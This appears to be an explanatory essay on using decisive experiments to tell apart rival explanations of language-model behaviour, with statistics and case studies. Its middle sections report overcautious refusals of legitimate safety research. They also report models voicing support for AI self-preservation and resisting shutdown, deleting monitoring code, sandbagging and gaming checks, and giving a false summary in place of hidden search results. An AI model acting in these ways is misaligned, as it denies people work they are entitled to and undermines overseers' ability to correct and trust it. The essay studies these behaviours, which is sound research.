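# Testing Rival Explanations of an AI Model's Behaviour with Decisive Experiments

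## What a decisive test of a model's behaviour is

A decisive test, or crucial experiment, is an experiment for which rival explanations make incompatible predictions, so its result should rule out all but one of them. The English philosopher Francis Bacon described the idea in 1620. Researchers now also use such tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large collections of examples. Nobody writes down the rules a model ends up following, so nobody can look up the line of code behind an odd behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, and nobody can check an explanation against them directly. An investigator can, however, change something and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

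In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a model developed by Google, received a 50-line animation script and a request to explain it. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which returned `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. According to Gemma's explanation, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but it actually returns values from 2 to 11. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 shifts the range to 2 to 11. The parameter `max` is badly named, since it sets how many different values are possible, not the highest value.

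A single wrong answer would show little, because a language model generates text partly at random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore drew 30 responses to the same prompt, and 26 misstated the range. The share of repeated samples in which a behaviour occurs is its behaviour rate, here 87 per cent.

Several causes could explain that number. Gemma might be unreliable at this sort of arithmetic. It might be relying on the parameter names, which suggest a lowest and a highest value. Or it might have reproduced the usual description of a very common recipe that the line resembles, `Math.floor(Math.random() * (max - min)) + min`, which really would return 2 to 9. These are rival explanations, meaning causal accounts of the same behaviour that cannot all be the whole truth. Each would account for the 26 errors, so another thousand responses to the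 original prompt would not help to choose between them.

A counterfactual edit might distinguish between the explanations. The investigator changes one feature of the prompt or environment, then samples the model again. Here the investigator, an AI system in an automated pipeline, renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, left the arithmetic and every call to the function unchanged, and drew 30 new responses. One contained the error. If the arithmetic had caused Gemma's trouble, the rate should have stayed near 26 in 30. At that rate, the chance of seeing at most one error in 30 responses would be below one in a billion billion.

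So the renaming rules out the arithmetic explanation, at least as the main cause. It does not rule out the recipe explanation, because `a` and `b` also make the code look less like the recipe. In further tests, `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, which is evidence against any explanation that needs the exact words of the recipe. `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it, so descriptive names in general were not the cause. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that names suggesting a range trigger the error. A looser recipe explanation, in which any range-like pair of names evokes the familiar snippet, would fit the results of all three renamings, but it is hard to say how far it differs from their conclusion.

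A response passed the yes/no check for the error if it gave the right range or no range at all. The fall to 1 in 30 therefore shows that the misstatement mostly went away, but not that Gemma worked out the correct range in the other 29 responses.

So the first renaming was a decisive test if the only candidate explanations were bad arithmetic and misleading names. If the recipe was also a candidate, the renaming was only a discriminating test, meaning a test whose expected outcome differs between at least two rivals, whether or not it settles the matter. Accepting the names explanation because the others have been ruled out is called elimination, and it can give the wrong answer if the correct explanation was missing from the original list.

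### Four things the question "why?" can ask for

Suppose one person explains Gemma's error by the parameter names, and another explains it by training data full of functions in which `max` really is the maximum. These explanations don't conflict, because "Why did it do that?" can ask for a feature of the input, a motive or disposition, an internal mechanism, or a cause in training, and a true answer of one kind doesn't rule out true answers of the other kinds.

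To explain a behaviour by a feature of the input is to name something in the prompt without which the behaviour would not have occurred, such as the names in the `randomNum` case. Karvonen and colleagues consider only explanations that can be tested by editing the prompt, and explicitly exclude the model's internal computation and its training data.

A disposition is a tendency that appears across many prompts. In another of their cases, a user asked a model to convert some code to MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work, and the converted program plotted a sine wave instead of the user's data. They attributed this to a strong default, because the sine wave also appeared with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. A motive is a disposition directed at a goal, so the behaviour should change as circumstances make it more or less useful for that goal. Safety researchers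 worry most about the case where a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, which they call evaluation awareness.

Explanations by mechanism describe the model's computation. Karvonen and colleagues retell an example from earlier research in which a model completed a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the model's internal state already represented a candidate word for the end of the second, and the model wrote towards that word. The same research also explains a behaviour by training. A model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the investigators traced this to faulty data from fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after its main training run. The data included prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

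Explanations are most clearly rivals when they are at the same level, as when they point to two features of the same prompt. Explanations at different levels can also be rivals if they predict different results for the same experiment. In the MATLAB case, one might have blamed something in the user's particular script, but then unrelated MATLAB prompts should not have produced sine waves, and they did. No such experiment can decide between explaining the `randomNum` error by names and explaining it by training until someone makes the training explanation more specific. For instance, they could add that the same error should occur in functions where the names suggest something other than a range.

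Motives are the hardest of the four to test in this way. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that never mentions being tested but may have acted on a suspicion that it was. They count this among the cases with no clean counterfactual. Editing a scenario to look less like a test tends to change other things about it too.

### From Bacon's fingerposts to Platt's routine

In *The New Organon*, Bacon considers an inquirer who cannot tell which of two causes produces an effect because both are usually present together. Bacon says the inquirer needs an *instantia crucis*, or "instance of the fingerpost", named after the signposts that stood where roads forked.

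One of Bacon's examples is weight. Either heavy bodies tend to the centre of the earth by their own nature, or the mass of the earth attracts them, in which case the pull should weaken with distance. He proposed taking a clock driven by falling lead weights and another driven by an iron spring, setting them to keep the same time, then carrying the weight-driven clock up a very high steeple and leaving the other below. If the earth attracts the weights, the weight-driven clock should run slower on the steeple, and faster at the bottom of a deep mine. The design already has the main parts of the `randomNum` experiment, including a single changed factor and a comparison.

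Bacon also saw that the conclusion from such a test can depend on something outside the experiment. He asked whether the tide is water moving from one side of the sea to the other, as in a shaken basin. If it is, a flood on one coast requires an ebb on another, so a flood in the Atlantic and the Pacific at the same hour would rule this explanation out. He suggested asking the inhabitants of Panama and Lima whether this happens. But he added that the rejection appears certain only "if we take it for granted that the earth is immovable". An auxiliary assumption is something that must hold for a test to bear on an explanation. Every test depends on some, and the physicist Pierre Duhem later based a general objection to crucial experiments on this fact.

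In a blog post on Isaac Newton's method, Walsh describes Bacon's procedure in four steps, which she takes from the scholar Claudia Dumitru. The investigator states what needs explaining, lists the competing explanations, derives from one of them a consequence incompatible with the others, and tests that consequence. On this reading, the list is assumed to include every possible explanation. If it leaves out the true cause, the later steps cannot correct the omission.

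The Latin name that stuck, *experimentum crucis*, came a little later. Dumitru (2013), in *Crucial Instances and Crucial Experiments in Bacon, Boyle, and Hooke*, traces it through the early Royal Society, where Robert Boyle used the phrase and Robert Hooke claimed two crucial experiments against Descartes' theory of colour. Isaac Newton later made the phrase famous. In 1666 he passed sunlight through a prism and got a band of colours. Either the prism was separating colours already present in white light, or it was changing the light. According to Linda Hall Library's *Isaac Newton* (2023), he then sent the red light alone through a second prism. If prisms change light, the red should have changed again, but it stayed red.

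Historians dispute the textbook picture of what Newton was claiming. Hamou (2018), in *Experimentum crucis*, argues that the experiment was meant to reveal the structure of a new phenomenon, and that the idea of it deciding between complete theories owes much to nineteenth-century philosophers. Takuwa (2018), in *A Comparison of Newton’s Use of Experimentum crucis and “Proof by Experiments”*, likewise finds that the first members of the Royal Society to use the term meant an experiment that shows a choice between alternatives and starts a discussion. Bacon used stronger language, also calling his fingerposts "Decisive and Judicial". The demanding modern sense is the one that matters for language models, because people want to know whether a test establishes the cause of a behaviour.

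*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) turned the crucial experiment from an occasional feat into a routine. John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why some sciences moved so much faster than others. He concluded that molecular biologists and high-energy physicists moved quickly because they followed a fixed cycle. They devise alternative hypotheses, then a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each, "as nearly as possible, exclude one or more of the hypotheses". They carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result, then start again with finer hypotheses about whatever remains. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the outcome of each experiment determines which branch to take.

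His neatest example comes from chemistry. If the bonds in benzene alternate between two kinds, there should be five derivatives with two substituted atoms, and if the bonds are all equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three, so counting the derivatives was enough to decide between the hypotheses, without any precise measurement.

Platt also drew on the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who held that a scientist with one hypothesis grows fond of it and forces the facts to fit, and that the cure is to consider several at once. Platt recommended asking of any explanation what experiment could disprove it. His evidence that the method is fast is a series of success stories, and critics have since complained that he idealised the fields he admired. He required each "crucial" experiment only to rule something out, and relied on repetition to narrow down the remaining explanations. The `randomNum`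 investigation proceeded the same way.

### What is different about a deployed model

A language model in public use behaves less consistently than benzene, which gives the same number of derivatives every time, and this affects what a test on the model can show.

A model's outputs vary from sample to sample, so the test has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. Four of Gemma's 30 responses to the original prompt (13 per cent) were free of the error, so a single error-free response after renaming the parameters would not show that the renaming had any effect.

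Developers can also change the model behind a product name, so an outsider who measures a baseline on Monday and tries an edit on Friday may be comparing two different systems. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by running the models on their own servers. They could do so because the developers had published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Users can't do this with a model that is available only through a company's website.

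Instructions that the user never sees can also affect a model's behaviour. The company that runs a service can put text ahead of the conversation, known as a system prompt, and can attach descriptions of tools that the model may call. In one of the investigations, a model made up a file name for a tool call because a system-prompt rule told it to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The prompt contained "xqc" as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the investigator replaced that default with an invented channel name, the behaviour disappeared. The more obvious explanation, that "xqc" is the name of a famous streamer, was therefore not enough to account for the lookup.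 A user who could read only the conversation would have had no reason to consider the default setting as a cause.

Outsiders can change the input and sample again, though they often control only part of it. The developer can do the same while seeing the whole prompt, and can also look inside the model. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone with the weights can record these, alter them or copy them from one run into another. Activations can sometimes also provide evidence about training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Karvonen and colleagues caution that behaviours which arise naturally do not stand out in the same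 way, because their cause tends to be an ordinary feature of the prompt.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before they answer or act, but reading it is not a reliable substitute for testing. Kang, Musker and colleagues, in *Schrödinger's CoT*, describe it as an open question how far this text depicts the process that produced the answer, and how far it rationalises an answer the model reached by other means, such as recall from memory. Gemma wrote no chain of thought in the `randomNum` case, because Karvonen and colleagues ran all the models in their main experiments without one. When they tested reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning visible, and some in which the reasoning misrepresented the cause.

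## Listing the rival explanations

The renaming test in the `randomNum` case looked decisive until someone thought of the recipe explanation. An incomplete list of explanations is most dangerous when the question is about motives, because very different motives can lead to the same action.

Suppose an AI company finds that its model has deleted code that monitors the model's actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses this example to show why the motive matters. The model may have deleted the code to make a program faster, without realising this was harmful. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model deleted the code to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.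 The deletion looks the same either way, so the behaviour underdetermines the motive, meaning that it does not show which of several possible motives was at work.

The post calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. An investigator usually needs a more detailed list of explanations.

### The usual rivals for a worrying action

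People worry most about intent, meaning that the model was pursuing a goal its developer would reject, such as avoiding shutdown. The post lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers found a more benign explanation. The ten were chosen to make that point, so the list can't be used to estimate how often intent is the true explanation, but it is a good guide to the alternatives.

One rival explanation is that the model was confused about its instructions. In a maths test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 found documentation describing what would happen if it scored too well, and often interpreted this as an instruction to do badly. In the dispute over models that resisted shutdown, one side argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority.

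Another explanation is lack of ability, which includes failing to notice that something is wrong. Researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve another model's general mathematical ability by rewriting its prompt. Kimi often tailored the prompt to the particular problems it had for checking its work. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, but the result would also fit a model that cheats only when it does not have to report on what it is doing.

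Models may also be role-playing. Researchers found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. Some Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then deliberately took it.

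Finally, a model may respond to harmless input as if it were an attack, because developers train models to resist prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text planted in something a model reads, such as a web page, to take control of its behaviour. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round a model's safety rules.

These explanations can overlap. For example, a model may role-play because it has recognised a test. The word "motive" may also be misleading. Jack Lindsey, a contributor to the post, points out that one part of a model's computation could drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. In the post, a motivation therefore means any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

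### Two explanations that were easy to miss

The first case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on the model's testing that its developer, Anthropic, published with it. During training, Anthropic had another AI system audit an early version of the model by playing the user and making up the output of the model's tools. The simulated user asked the model what it would most like to look up. The model chose interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and ran a web search. The auditor returned invented news reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The system prompt had said that the user would not see the search results. The model told the user that the field was progressing in interesting ways and presented what it already knew as recent developments.

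Anthropic thinks the behaviour most likely came from training against prompt injection, which had taught the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool outputs. On this explanation, the model left out the reports, which were in fact fake, because it treated them as an attack. Two other natural explanations are that the model was protecting Anthropic's reputation, or that it had carelessly answered from memory.

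To check, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into components called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature related to prompt injection was active on the search results, and one labelled "ignoring prompt injections" was active just before the reply. Anthropic found a similar pattern in other training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. That instruction could not have embarrassed Anthropic, so the model's silence there did not depend on a motive to protect the company.

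But the features also supported the reading that the model was concealing something. One labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" was active, and so was one for fake explanations. Anthropic also had the model write 30 analyses of the transcript as if for a separate document, and 12 raised the concern that the reply was uncooperative or deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model had identified an attack and had also represented its own silence as a form of concealment. Training to ignore attacks explains why the model left the reports out, but it doesn't explain as well why the model replaced them with a false summary. Anthropic's account doesn't include a run with the same fake scandal at another company, which would have tested the reputation explanation more directly.

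The second case began when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage research. It asked them to act as research assistants inside an AI company, on tasks such as changing an AI model's behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that none of the three Claude models it tested sabotaged the research, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research.

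The reasons the models gave suggest that they were defending AI systems against human control. According to Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they often said that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and important to preserve. They also objected to helping train themselves, and to making changes with such broad effects without human approval. But changing whether the model being altered was the assistant itself or a different one made no difference to the overall refusal rate, which counts against simple self-protection. Refusals were far more common when the research had a safety-related goal than when it had a general one, such as improving mathematical performance.

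Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a less obvious explanation, that the models were reacting too strongly to language common in jailbreaks, such as a user justifying a request in advance or explaining at length why it is legitimate. Anthropic reached this conclusion after reproducing the refusals with its own requests for help with safety research and finding that they were often easy to avoid by rewording. On Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from around 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models to 14 per cent for Opus 4.6. AISI's tests found refusal rates of 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 60 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Opus 4.6.

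Anthropic also examined a request that Opus 4.6 still refused, which asked for a program to disguise test prompts so that a model could not tell it was being evaluated. Features related to harm and deception were active on the user's request, before the model began its reply. This is good evidence that the model classified the request as harmful, but weaker evidence that it did so because of jailbreak-like wording. The features became active around the words about the tested model being unable to tell, and those words describe the task itself, which does involve deceiving a model.

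Some of AISI's observations also fit the wording explanation badly. One researcher could not get Sonnet 4.5 to help with a project that involved making models report that they were in real use when they were being tested, until the researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important. If justifying a request in advance triggers refusals, the document should have made Sonnet more likely to refuse. The pre-release Opus 4.5, however, refused even with the document. That version was also rarely certain, in AISI's scenarios, that someone was trying to trick it into doing harm, although it could have reacted to suspicious wording without saying so. AISI also found that Opus 4.6 often did the technical work while stating that it disapproved of the research. Wording probably accounts for some of the refusals, but an objection to the research itself probably accounts for others, so that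 objection should stay on the list.

### Where hypotheses come from

In both cases Anthropic could think of explanations more easily because it knew what it had trained its models to resist. Outsiders usually have to start from the transcript, and the most useful part is often the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a software library, but existing errors in the code blocked it. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi used a workaround that violated its instructions instead of fixing all the errors. Its reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", so the investigators suspected laziness and tested for it.

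A chain of thought can help in listing explanations even if it is inaccurate. If it gives a false reason, that reason goes on the list and a test can eliminate it. An omission does more damage, because the investigator may never think of what was left out. In the refusal that Anthropic examined, Opus 4.6 claimed in its reasoning that the program would undermine safety evaluations, though the program's purpose was to improve them. Anthropic found this odd and checked whether it was a cover story. Where the claim appeared, it found no features suggesting concealment beyond those already active on the request.

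Future models may reason in text that people can't follow, or without text at all. Some researchers would accept this as long as a monitor could still use the reasoning to predict whatever it needed to know about the model's behaviour. Rohin Shah, another contributor to the post, disagrees. He argues that even a chain of thought that let an investigator answer every yes-or-no question correctly would not be enough, because the investigator also needs it to come up with the right questions. For example, few people reading the search-results transcript would have thought to ask whether the model believed it was under attack.

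AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 are a small example of the problem. Souly and colleagues found no mention in GPT-5's visible output that it might be in a test, but they did not have access to its reasoning. They note that they could see less of GPT-5 than of the Claude models. GPT-5 may never have suspected a test, or it may have suspected one in the reasoning they could not see.

For now, the reasoning of at least some models seems readable. Anthropic trained one copy of Opus 4.5 on reasoning text from an earlier version, and another on the same text paraphrased by a different model. The paraphrasing should have removed most information hidden in the exact wording, but the two copies did about equally well on competition mathematics. So most of the information the model uses for such problems is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model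 would write down an awkward motive.

### How hard is it to think of the right explanation?

Interpretability tools are another possible source of hypotheses. Researchers often defend them by arguing that a tool too unreliable to settle a question might still suggest an answer. To test whether a tool was needed for this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published case studies of a tool that describes activations in plain language. Two were the rhyming couplet and the replies in Russian. In the third, a model ignored a calculator's wrong output without saying so and gave the right answer, because it had already worked out the answer while reading the question. In the fourth, a model kept stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer during training.

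Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses, sampling each model ten times per behaviour. Opus 4.8 judged where in each list the published cause first appeared. It was among the first three guesses in all ten samples for six of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. The exceptions were Opus 4.5 on the Russian replies, at 6 in 10, and Opus 4.1 on the couplet, at 8 in 10. The published cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 samples.

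The calculator case shows that a tool can mislead investigators at first. Anthropic investigated what appears to be the same behaviour in Opus 4.6. Its first analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so it began by asking whether the model meant to deceive. It then traced the computation and found that the model had used an answer worked out earlier. Given only a description of the behaviour, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both guessed that cause first every time.

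Karvonen and colleagues suggest from these results that choosing between hypotheses is an important skill to improve. They expect, but did not test, that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find an approximately correct explanation. An investigator with 100 candidates would still have a great deal of testing to do.

The experiment is small, with only four behaviours, each with a cause that fits in a sentence. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which could have steered the guesses. They chose guessing models whose training data predated the paper containing the case studies, but other researchers had already published the couplet result in 2025, so the models may have known it. A more basic limitation is that researchers had already found all four causes, so the experiment could not include a behaviour whose true cause nobody had thought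 of.

Scientists often accept a theory because it has beaten its known rivals, which is reliable only if the true theory, or something close to it, was among those considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford uses history to argue that it often was not. Using nineteenth-century theories of heredity as his main examples, he claims that able scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists came to accept. He concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position with their most fundamental theories. He still accepts eliminating rival theories as a method when there is good reason to think that the list covers all the likely options.

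Michael Devitt replied in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (2011) that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to how often present ones fail. This is less reassuring for people who study language models, since their methods are only a few years old. Anjan Chakravartty replied instead, in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2008), that an unconceived theory need not overturn everything in the current one, because the best-supported parts may survive. The results of experiments on prompts can survive in a similar way. Whatever explanation eventually replaces "misleading names", renaming the parameters will still have made Gemma's error almost disappear.

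Stanford's argument matters more when an investigator is trying to identify a language model's motive than when they are looking for the part of a prompt that caused its behaviour. A prompt has a limited number of parts, and an investigator can delete them one at a time to find a cause that nobody had guessed, although this can miss causes that work only in combination. An investigator can't go through every possible motive in the same way. They can add "something else" to the list as a reminder that it may be incomplete, but "something else" makes no prediction, so no experiment can eliminate it.

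## Working out what each explanation predicts and choosing a test

An explanation such as "the parameter names misled Gemma" does not specify the result of any experiment, so before testing it the investigator has to work out, for each test they might run, how often the error should occur if the explanation is true. They should do this for every explanation on the list before running any tests, because afterwards it is easy to believe that a favourite explanation predicted whatever happened.

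The table shows what four explanations of the `randomNum` error predict for each of four possible tests. "High" means the error rate should stay near the original 87 per cent, and "low" means the error should mostly disappear.

| Explanation | Same prompt again | Rename to `a`, `b` | Rename to `upper`, `lower` | Rename to `multiplier`, `offset` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma is bad at this arithmetic | High | High | High | High |
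| Names that suggest a range mislead it | High | Low | High | Low |
| The exact words `max` and `min` evoke a familiar recipe | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Any descriptive names mislead it | High | Low | High | High |
| *Observed* | *High* | *Low* | *High* | *Low* |

Changing the call from `randomNum(10, 2)` to `randomNum(10, 3)` would be as useless as sampling the same prompt again, because all four explanations predict that the error will continue. No single renaming separates all four, but each explanation predicts a different pattern across the three renamings. Gemma's responses matched only the pattern predicted by the explanation that names suggesting a range cause the error.

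The looser recipe explanation would have the same row as the range explanation, so the investigator needs another column to separate them. They could keep `max` and `min` but spread the calculation over several lines, so that the code no longer looks like the recipe. If the look of the code matters, the error should become rarer.

Sometimes no available experiment can tell two explanations apart. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, simulated 60 gene networks with invented genes and put one hidden fault in each. Because they built the networks, they could calculate what every permitted experiment would show under every possible fault. In 14 networks, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 39, other faults fitted too, but the permitted experiments could tell them from the true one. In the remaining 7, at least one wrong fault would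 have given the same results as the true one in every permitted experiment. Nobody can calculate all the results in advance for a language model, so the investigator has to derive the predictions by reasoning, which AI agents also find difficult.

The investigator also needs to fix in advance what counts as each predicted result. Karvonen and colleagues had their pipeline write one yes/no question about each behaviour before any editing began, and a separate model used that question to mark every response. Without such a rule, an investigator could respond to an inconvenient result by deciding that a vague answer counted as an error. In the more thorough version of the pipeline, the investigator agent ran about 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour, some meant to refute the main competing explanations.

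### How strongly a result favours one explanation

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is under one explanation than under another. To calculate it for the `a` and `b` renaming, the investigator has to replace the predictions "high" and "low" with numbers. If bad arithmetic causes the error, the error rate should stay at 87 per cent. If the names cause it, the rate should be low but perhaps not zero, because Gemma might sometimes make the error for other reasons, so the investigator might assume 10 per cent.

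If each response contains the error with probability *p*, the probability of exactly one error in 30 responses is 30 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²⁹. The three factors are the number of responses in which the error could occur, the chance of an error in that response, and the chance that the other 29 are free of it. The result is about 0.14 when *p* is 10 per cent and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ when *p* is 87 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 3 × 10²³ in favour of the names.

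The investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the two explanations before the test to get the odds after it. Even someone who had thought bad arithmetic a million times more likely than misleading names would have to change their mind. The choice of 10 per cent hardly matters, because the ratio would still be above 10²⁰ if the names explanation had predicted 30 per cent.

So sampling noise is not the main limit on a test like this one. Karvonen and colleagues drew only 10 responses per edit when they produced investigations in bulk as training data, and one error in 10 would still have given a likelihood ratio of about 4 million. But the recipe that depends on the exact words `max` and `min` predicts the same low rate after this renaming as the range explanation does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many responses the investigator collects.

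Noise matters much more for rare behaviours, which include many of those that worry safety researchers. Suppose a model does something harmful in 3 per cent of responses, and an explanation predicts that a certain edit will reduce this to 1 per cent. Seeing no harmful responses in a sample of 30 would favour that explanation over one that predicts no change by less than 2 to 1. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by investigating only behaviours that occurred in at least 30 per cent of responses.

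### Choosing the most informative test

An investigator can't run every test they think of, so it helps to know which is likely to be most useful. Expected information gain is the average amount a test's result should reduce their uncertainty about which explanation is true.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about which explanation is correct. If the explanations have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, in units called bits. It is highest when the explanations are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit. To calculate the gain from a test, the investigator takes each possible result in turn, updates the probabilities as if it had occurred, and works out the new entropy. They then average these entropies, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtract the average from the original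 entropy.

Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and an edit would make the behaviour disappear with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Whatever happens, one explanation ends up with a probability of 0.9. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the edit would instead make the behaviour disappear with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the result changes much less. The explanation that gave 0.6 rises from 0.5 to about 0.55 if the behaviour disappears, and falls to about 0.44 if it persists. The expected gain is about 0.007 bits, so the investigator would have to repeat this test more than 70 times to learn as much as from one run of the first.

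Repeating the test helps if the probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 are rates for single responses. The investigator can then draw about 270 responses and pick the right explanation roughly 95 per cent of the time. But the figures might instead reflect the investigator's doubt about whether the edit should work, because the explanations are too vague to give a clear prediction. More responses to the same edit won't remove that doubt, so the investigator has to make the explanations more precise or find a different edit.

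The method can lead an investigator to a test they would not have chosen by instinct. If we treat the four explanations in the table as equally likely and their predictions as certain, the starting entropy is 2 bits. Renaming to `a` and `b` separates one explanation from the other three, for an expected gain of 0.81 bits. Renaming to `multiplier` and `offset` splits them two against two and gains 1 bit, so it is the better test to run first. If the error disappears, as it did, renaming to `upper` and `lower` then decides between the remaining two, so two renamings in this order would have been enough. But an investigator who had thought only of arithmetic and range-like names would have had no reason to prefer `multiplier` and `offset`, because both renamings yield 1 bit for those two explanations.

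This approach comes from statisticians choosing between models of physical processes. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, started with several possible mechanisms for a phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. After every experiment, they recalculated which conditions would best discriminate between the models, and used those for the next one. Their measure, the expected fall in entropy, took noise into account, because conditions under which the models disagree widely are still a poor choice if the uncertainty there is just as wide.

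Sidik (1972), in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, added a rule for when to stop experimenting and accept the most probable model. This procedure always selects a model, even if the true one is not among the candidates. The researcher must also supply a prior probability for each model and know how noisy the measurements are.

People studying language models rarely have predictions as exact as these methods assume. Vatcheva (2000) used Box and Hill's criterion to choose experiments that distinguish between models that predict ranges of values instead of single numbers. This is closer to the situation of someone investigating Gemma, because their explanation predicts a low error rate after renaming, but not an exact figure such as 10 per cent.

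### Why watching is not enough

Some explanations make identical predictions about everything a system does when left alone, so only watching it, for however long, gives no information about which is true. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) showed this with simple AI agents that move around a grid.

In one environment used by Déletang and colleagues, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and chooses its direction at random. The other tries to copy it, but acts at random 10 per cent of the time. The analyst has to find out which agent leads. The researchers built two causal models from 1,000 simulated runs, one with blue as leader and one with red. Both models fitted the runs equally well, because the agents usually move together whichever one leads. The probability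 that blue was the leader therefore stayed at 0.5 after any observation.

They then forced the red agent to step left. If blue is the leader, it ignores this and moves left or right with equal probability. If blue is the imitator, it will probably go left too. When blue went right, the probability that it was the leader rose to 0.823. When it went left, the probability fell to 0.361. The likelihood ratios are about 4.7 to 1 in favour of blue leading and 1.8 to 1 against, so a single forced step discriminates between the explanations but isn't decisive. The analyst can repeat the test. These figures imply that an imitating blue agent would follow red about 89 per cent of the time. If blue followed red ten times out of ten, the odds would be about 320 to 1 that red was the leader.

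Another of their experiments separated the explanations almost completely. An agent saw a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end, depending on which it had seen. It might remember the tile, or it might walk straight to one wall and follow it to the correct turn, without needing to remember the tile. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with an internal memory and one without, and both turned the correct way in at least 97 per cent of ordinary runs. They then pushed each agent across to the opposite wall partway along. An agent that remembered the tile should cross back, while one that followed the wall should carry on and turn the wrong way. The agent with memory still turned the correct way 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent without memory did so 10.7 per cent of the time after one kind of tile and 0.4 per cent after the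 other.

The same problem arises with language models. In ordinary code, parameters called `max` and `min` often appear in functions that use the familiar recipe, so someone who only collected Gemma's mistakes could not tell whether the names or the recipe caused them.

Déletang and colleagues say they chose small worlds in which the possible causes were easy to see. They describe thinking of the right hypotheses and experiments as the main difficulty, and suggest this may be harder when studying language models. They also reported probabilities without confidence intervals, which they acknowledge could lead an analyst to underestimate how likely a failure is.

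### Would the test have caught a mistake?

Likelihood ratios and information gain compare the explanations on a list. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, begins with a single claim and asks how hard anyone has tried to refute it. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she says a claim has support if it passes a test that "probably would have found evidence" against it had it been false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. She wrote in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a claim's survival counts for little if nobody has done anything that could have refuted it. Being well tested in this sense is different from being highly probable.

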